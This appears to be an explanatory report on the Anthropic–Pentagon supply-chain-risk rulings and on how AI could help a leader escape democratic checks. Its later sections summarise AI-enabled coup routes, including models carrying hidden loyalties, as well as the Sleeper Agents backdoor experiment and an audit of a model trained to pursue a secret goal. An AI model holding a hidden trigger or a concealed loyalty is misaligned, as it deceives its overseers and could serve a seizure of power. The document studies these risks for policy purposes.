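By the summer, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and warned instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only basis for its case.

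Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition, which she read as applying to covert sabotage by an adversary, not to an open disagreement about contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken procedural rules. It gave Congress no discussion of milder measures, although the law requires one. Its own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

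Anthropic's main loss was on presidential power. It had argued that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to drop a vendor, but Lin found it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. A future president could therefore try a similar order without the insults and with better-documented reasons. Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

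### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Trump appointed both. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

Katsas began with the text of the 2018 law, under which a supply-chain risk exists if "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

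Anthropic replied that it has no way to switch Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. He also accepted Hegseth's decision to exclude Claude entirely rather than examine every use of it by every major contractor, which would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

The constitutional claims also failed. Katsas held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it because the Pentagon needed to act quickly. The Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had rejected the appeal on 3 June. On the free speech claim, Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But he found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulation.

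Henderson read the statute more narrowly. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the more specific words before it. Here "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she concluded that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did meet the definition, which appears to be an error, perhaps a missing "not".

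Katsas's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. But that change widens the group of people who can pose a risk without settling what they have to do to pose one, and Henderson's reading of that requirement fits the rest of the list better. The majority's reading also covers a great deal of ordinary safety work. Frontier developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and one could say they all "manipulate" a product to "deny" a function. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

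The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law, but the judges disagree about motive. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting regulation, and there is little evidence that it did. Lin asked whether officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them during the dispute, and Michael's memo contains direct evidence that they did.

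### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

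The government appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. No appeal of Lin's August ruling has been publicly reported. One would not be surprising, since the government has defended nearly all of its actions so far.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and so can contractors in work unrelated to the Pentagon. A company that uses Claude throughout its business may have difficulty separating the two kinds of work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

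### Who should decide what the military may do

The government argues that democratic accountability requires the elected president and Congress, rather than an unelected executive such as Amodei, to decide what the armed forces may do, with courts ruling on whether it is legal. If every supplier could add its own moral limits, officers would have to check each company's policies before an operation, and the rules of war would depend partly on which companies had won the contracts. A company with good values might also be sold to an owner with worse ones.

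Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a swarm of incoming drones may have only seconds to respond. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Buyers have to rely more on trust in a product's maker when they cannot inspect the product, and at the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

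These are good reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, but much weaker reasons to punish the company. Refusing to sell a product for two purposes is not a veto, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, similarly argues that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but chose a rarely used security law.

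The government's best answer is that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply. Katsas's "clean break" would solve this real problem. But Michael did not cite this in his memo as a reason for the designation, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors. The problem also cannot justify banning Claude at the housing finance agency or forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military.

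The limit on autonomous warfare is also easier to defend than the argument about vetoes implies. An aircraft maker may specify a maximum load without claiming authority over the air force, and Anthropic similarly based its limit on Claude's reliability. The comparison is weaker for surveillance, because Anthropic objected partly to the activity itself. Even there, the government can still act after a company declines, as long as someone else will supply the tool.

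Based on Lin's findings, the February orders were authoritarian-leaning because their main purpose was to punish a critic. The later exclusion from Pentagon systems is harder to classify. It was severe procurement policy if the D.C. Circuit is right about the motive, but Michael's memo appears to show that Anthropic's criticism also contributed to the decision.

### What it cost, and what other companies accepted

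Anthropic could have afforded to lose the July 2025 agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1.4% of the $7 billion in annualized revenue that Amodei reported that October. But the company told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. Most of that loss would come from customers who feared for their own government business. More than 100 large customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

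These are Anthropic's own estimates, and a company asking for an injunction has reason to make them large. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had continued to grow. Lin gave this little weight because most of the growth the government cited came after she blocked the ban. The growth does suggest that the surviving designation, which covers only Pentagon work, costs the company much less than the original orders would have.

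The evidence of chilled speech is mostly what people said they feared. In a brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Nobody has counted the people who stayed silent, which would be very hard to do. Many people did speak up. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Current contractors, who have the most to lose, mostly spoke through associations such as TechNet (2026). After the September ruling, another association, CCIA, called the precedent troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*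 (2026).

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department claimed to have agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost its largest government customer, so his description is not neutral. Lin's order does not reproduce OpenAI's contract, and the memo is not enough to tell whether the layer would stop a use that Anthropic prohibited.

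The eight companies whose systems the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May presumably accepted an "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth had ordered that every such contract include one. A company can accept that clause and still monitor how people use its model or train the model to refuse some tasks. Such measures might provide real protection, but under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning they could also make the company a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon later objected to them.

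The government remained interested in Anthropic's models. Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports that month said the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was already using it. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its products. The government gave her no evidence for another possible explanation, that officials thought the benefits of Mythos outweighed the danger.

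### Setting a safety limit after these rulings

A company that wants to limit military uses now needs to know how many of its other customers sell to the government, because it may lose them as well as the contract, even if it eventually wins in court. Anthropic could survive losing a $200 million agreement and pay for two lawsuits at once. A startup that gets most of its revenue from defence contractors probably could not, and would have a strong reason to accept the clause.

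How a company sets the limit also matters. Anthropic's written record helped it considerably in California. Its emails explained the technical reasons, remained respectful, and offered help with a transition, which made it hard for the government to portray the company as a saboteur. Its idea of granting exceptions by telephone hurt its case. A better limit would state in advance what test results would be enough to lift it and define any emergency exception clearly enough for an officer to use without asking the company.

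Public criticism is of uncertain value to a company. The courts agree that the Constitution protects a company's advocacy, but the D.C. Circuit does not extend that protection to refusing a contract term. A company that refuses quietly may avoid provoking officials, but it will have little basis for claiming retaliation if they punish it anyway. The public also would not know that the government had asked the company to remove the limit.

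Anthropic kept both of its limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but this probably did not make military AI much safer. The Pentagon moved to other suppliers, and Anthropic's limits do not apply to their models. The limits would have more effect if every major developer adopted them, but a joint refusal to sell could raise antitrust problems and would strengthen the complaint about unelected executives. Congress could avoid both problems by writing the limits into law. They would then bind the Pentagon and every vendor, and an "any lawful use" clause would automatically include them.

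## Whether AI could help a leader escape democratic checks

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Both uses are central to a broader argument that AI could help a leader escape democratic checks. A leader who wants to defy the courts, silence critics or stay in office after losing an election has always needed many people to help, and those people could refuse. If AI could do much of their work, their refusal would matter less.

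### The argument, step by step

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, and lawmakers voted within three hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the vote had been possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively.

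People can also stop a plan by exposing it. Suppose an illegal plan needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of telling a judge or a journalist. The chance that all 500 keep quiet is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%. If AI cuts the number of people needed to 20, the chance that all of them keep quiet rises to about 82%. People influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a smaller group is generally easier to keep loyal and quiet.

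AI can already do some of the work of repression, such as reading messages, matching faces and sorting records, so repression could require far fewer people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had roughly 90,000 employees and 180,000 informants for a population of 16 million. At the same ratio, watching everyone in the United States would take nearly 6 million people, far more than the federal government's civilian workforce.

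In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people will often refuse orders they find too inhumane. He fears that a powerful AI could search billions of conversations for signs of disloyalty, and that a handful of people could command an army of drones. He would completely rule out democracies using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He treats autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy as harder cases, since a democracy may need them to defend itself.

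Amodei sells AI to governments and was negotiating with the Pentagon when he published the essay. Critics again accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others pointed to its Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But it does little to help Anthropic's sales that the essay also lists AI companies among the threats.

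Refusal can also undermine democracy when an official quietly blocks a lawful policy that people voted for, as supporters of Trump's dismissals of officials often argue. AI that reliably carried out lawful orders might even make government more responsive to voters. The argument is therefore about unlawful orders and what happens when too few people are left to refuse them.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

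*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help a leader escape democratic checks. It focuses mainly on future systems that match or exceed human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and persuasion, and identifies three routes by which a small group could use them to take power.

One way a leader could escape democratic checks is to replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to that leader alone. This would probably be the easiest route for a president, who already has legal command of the armed forces and federal agencies. Each step could have an ordinary justification, such as saving money or keeping up with China.

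Another route is to give a model a hidden loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests but later serve whoever it was loyal to, and if it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. This would suit a company executive or a spy with access to training. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that something similar is technically possible. They trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert weaknesses when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Reacting to a date is much simpler than serving a person's interests over many years, so the experiment supports only part of the scenario.

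The remaining route is exclusive access to AI capabilities. A group with the only model able to break into most computer systems could disable its opponents before they understood what was happening. The NSA gets access to new models up to 30 days early, which creates a mild version of this imbalance. A month's lead in hacking is useful for defence and would not be enough for a coup, but it gives the executive branch an advantage over Congress, the courts and the states. That advantage would matter more if models improved faster.

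*AI-Enabled Coups* is an analysis of what could happen, and no group has ever taken power in any of these ways. There is more evidence on the narrower claim that AI helps a government control its population.

### What Chinese police gained from facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether unrest led Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduced unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched these with police purchases recorded in a database of nearly 3 million government contracts. They followed these quarter by quarter in each prefecture, a district below the level of a province.

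Police bought more facial recognition software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. To check whether unrest was the cause, the researchers looked at unrest attributable to local weather, which affects whether people gather but gives police little other reason to buy software. This produced a larger estimate of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

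Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually increases unrest. In a prefecture whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, so wealth or good local government is unlikely to explain the result. The estimate of a quarter is less certain than the others, because two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

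The study found that a year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people and put a larger share of new hires in desk jobs. This bears on the argument about refusal because police needed fewer new patrol officers, though nobody measured whether officers had ever refused orders.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, a 49% increase. Some were for commercial customers, and the company's chance of starting to export roughly tripled. A government that buys AI for political control may therefore also be funding improvements in AI.

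Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their unrest data come from news reports, so police who discouraged reporting could seem to have reduced unrest. However, the researchers cite evidence that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. The bigger difficulty is applying the results to a democracy, because an American police department that used the same software against protesters would face lawsuits, press scrutiny and elections.

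### What US federal agencies already do

American agencies use AI surveillance most visibly in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that combines records to help officers choose whom to deport and track who has left. ICE relies on its general authority under immigration law to find and remove people in the country illegally. It usually needs no warrant to search records the government already holds.

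ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with photographs in government databases. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. According to an internal document the site later published, people cannot decline a scan. The government can keep photographs taken with the app for 15 years, even those of citizens. Immigration officers may legally question people they believe to be foreign, but Congress has passed no law on scanning faces in the street.

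Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. The law gives the department wide discretion to revoke visas, but in September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. Evidence at the trial showed that people still did much of the work. A team of analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a private website.

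Agencies can also buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have maintained that the ruling does not stop them from buying similar data from brokers. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they used such data. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to require a warrant, but it never became law.

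In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that this gap is older than AI but that AI makes it much more serious, because software can now analyse data that nobody had time to read. The Constitution leaves other gaps. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. With AI, it could then transcribe the recordings and estimate the loyalties of most citizens.

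Current uses of AI are still well short of freeing a leader from democratic checks. Most of the documented systems help enforce immigration laws that Congress passed, and voters elected a president who had promised mass deportations. AI has not replaced the people who do this enforcement either. In January 2026 the administration announced that ICE had hired 12,000 officers and agents in less than a year, more than doubling its force. The visa reviews are the most worrying case, because officials used them to find people based on what they had said. Based on the judge's findings, that use was authoritarian-leaning, and the same software could search citizens' posts with few changes.

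### Have American checks weakened?

The argument matters more if those in power are already weakening the limits on them. Two of the best-known measures of democracy recorded a decline in the United States in 2025, though they differ on its size. One comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, whose scores appear in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The other comes from Freedom House, an American nonprofit, in *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

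| | V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | Freedom House's index |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the scores | Over 4,200 scholars and other experts worldwide, whose ratings a statistical model combines | Analysts and outside advisers, who answer a fixed list of questions |
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 |
| US score for 2024 | 0.75 | 84 |
| US score for 2025 | 0.57 | 81 |
| Fall in one year | 24% | 4% |
| Category | No longer a "liberal democracy" | Still "Free" |

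In the ratings by V-Dem's experts, the score for Congress's limits on the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom House gave similar reasons, including gridlock in Congress, wider claims of presidential power and reprisals for nonviolent speech. Its score for the US had fallen by 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties.

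V-Dem and Freedom House differ partly because they calculate their scores differently. V-Dem multiplies some components, so weakness in one reduces the value of the others, while Freedom House adds up its points. Freedom House counts countries with 70 points or more as free, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*. The United States could therefore fall a good deal further without changing category.

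Critics object that such scores depend on opinion. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Their study predates 2025. But academics are mostly to the left of Trump's voters, and because the two organisations' experts follow the same news, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. HeraldNet's *It's a free country* adds that the administration's cuts to foreign aid affected Freedom House, although its annual survey takes no government money.

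White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales called V-Dem's findings "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization" and described Trump as a champion of democracy and the most transparent president ever, according to Connecticut Public (2026). A better defence is that the Constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch, and that a Congress led by the president's party may choose not to object. The Supreme Court has also accepted some of the administration's claims, including over federal spending.

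Some of the evidence does not depend on experts' opinions. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders and 49 new laws in 2025, and note that Trump dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct, at 17 or more agencies. Issuing many orders is ordinary politics, but removing so many inspectors general weakens a check whatever the motive. The direction of the two scores therefore seems right, though V-Dem's 24% is not a precise measurement.

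V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so its 2025 election score still reflects the 2024 vote, which it considers free and fair. The president's party then lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which is strong evidence that elections still limit those in power. The decline in 2025 also had little to do with AI. Members of Congress stopped questioning the president mainly for partisan reasons, so a leader can weaken that check without any new technology. But AI could make it harder for voters in the next election, or the next group of officials, to restore that check.

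### How strong are the objections?

Governments adopt technology slowly, which is a good reason to doubt that a coup using AI is near. Agencies have old computers and long buying procedures, and Anthropic itself thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare. A leader who dismissed loyal soldiers before the AI systems replacing them worked would become weaker. But security forces may adopt AI faster than other agencies. Chinese police bought facial recognition within three months of unrest, and ICE gave its officers Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, without waiting for a law on its use.

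The courts and the states are more durable obstacles. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued, and about a week later he announced that the troops would leave. States and thousands of local offices run American elections, so no single computer system controls the count. States can also cut off federal access to their data. In August 2025 Illinois officials found that Flock, which runs licence-plate cameras, had broken state law by giving federal border agents access to Illinois records, and Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies.

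These checks work partly because people obey them. A National Guard commander who ignores a court order risks prison, a threat that has no effect on a drone. If most of a force were automated, a judge's order would affect only the few people controlling it, and they might expect a pardon. Federalism helps because governors command their own police and Guard units, but those units would be at a disadvantage against much better federal AI.

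AI also helps people who monitor the government. A reporter can search a million documents in an afternoon, and a small legal charity can prepare cases that once needed a large firm. But Amodei argues that defences work only if the defenders have AI about as powerful as the attackers'. Citizens can now use very good commercial models, but they lack the government's records and power to arrest people. They also depend on companies that officials can pressure. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of immigration officers, after the attorney general demanded it. The administration said the app put officers in danger.

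Another objection is that AI companies are a greater danger than political leaders. The companies that train frontier models know them best and reach hundreds of millions of users through them, and Musk's changes to Grok show how easily an owner can alter what a model tells the public. Amodei compares the danger to the East India Company, which took on many powers of a state, and concludes that AI cannot safely be entrusted entirely to either companies or governments. Companies still lack police, courts and the power to tax, so a president is the more immediate danger. But any safeguard that relies on a company to restrain the president gives that company more power, and any law that lets the president override the company shifts power back to the president.

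AI now makes it cheaper for a government to find and follow people, which is the part of the argument with good evidence. No AI can yet replace the many thousands of soldiers, officials and election workers whose help a president would need to stay in office after losing an election. That could change quickly if models keep improving, and safeguards would be much harder to introduce afterwards.

### Who would enforce the safeguards

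One proposal is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier should. In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its model Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models but not necessarily specialised ones, and a president would be most likely to use a specialised government model.

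To refuse an unlawful order, a model also has to recognise it. It might be asked only to match a list of names with addresses, without being told that the names belong to judges. A model that refuses too readily obstructs legitimate work, while one that accepts the president's lawyers as the final authority on what is lawful is a weak check. Because the company trains the model, it would have to enforce this safeguard against its own customer, and could be designated a supply-chain risk for doing so. Congress could remove that danger by protecting refusals of clearly illegal acts.

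Auditors could search models for hidden loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Auditors would therefore need much more than ordinary access, and they might still miss a goal that skilled people had worked hard to conceal.

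CAISI has the most obvious role in such audits, but its staff were reporting to the White House in autumn 2026, so it could not be relied on to expose a loyalty to the president. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies on behalf of Congress, would be more independent. It would need technical staff, security clearances and a legal right to inspect the models that agencies actually use. Private auditors could also check the companies, so that neither the agencies nor the companies audit themselves.

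Sharing access to powerful AI would address the danger of exclusive capabilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several institutions have such AI, so that no small group can use it unwatched. Amodei would also give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, the right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's. Congress and the courts could buy their own systems and run them without the president's help. But wider access to a model that can hack or design weapons also gives criminals and foreign spies more chances to steal or misuse it. Giving a bipartisan committee supervised access is safer than releasing the model to everyone.

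Legal limits on surveillance are the most practical safeguard now, because they restrict something agencies already do. Congress could require a warrant before an agency buys Americans' data. Amodei also wants a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in the United States, and he suggests letting judges or a legal review panel control an off switch for autonomous weapons abroad. Trump could veto such laws, but Congress could attach limits to spending bills he needs.

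The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute officials for following the president's orders, so a surveillance law should let the people affected sue. It could also let state attorneys general sue, and it could require agencies to report each use to members of both parties. Even then, federal judges' orders might not be enforced, because the marshals who carry them out work for the Justice Department. A law could reduce this weakness by requiring a named officer to approve each arrest or use of force that an AI system recommends, so that at least one legally responsible person can still refuse.
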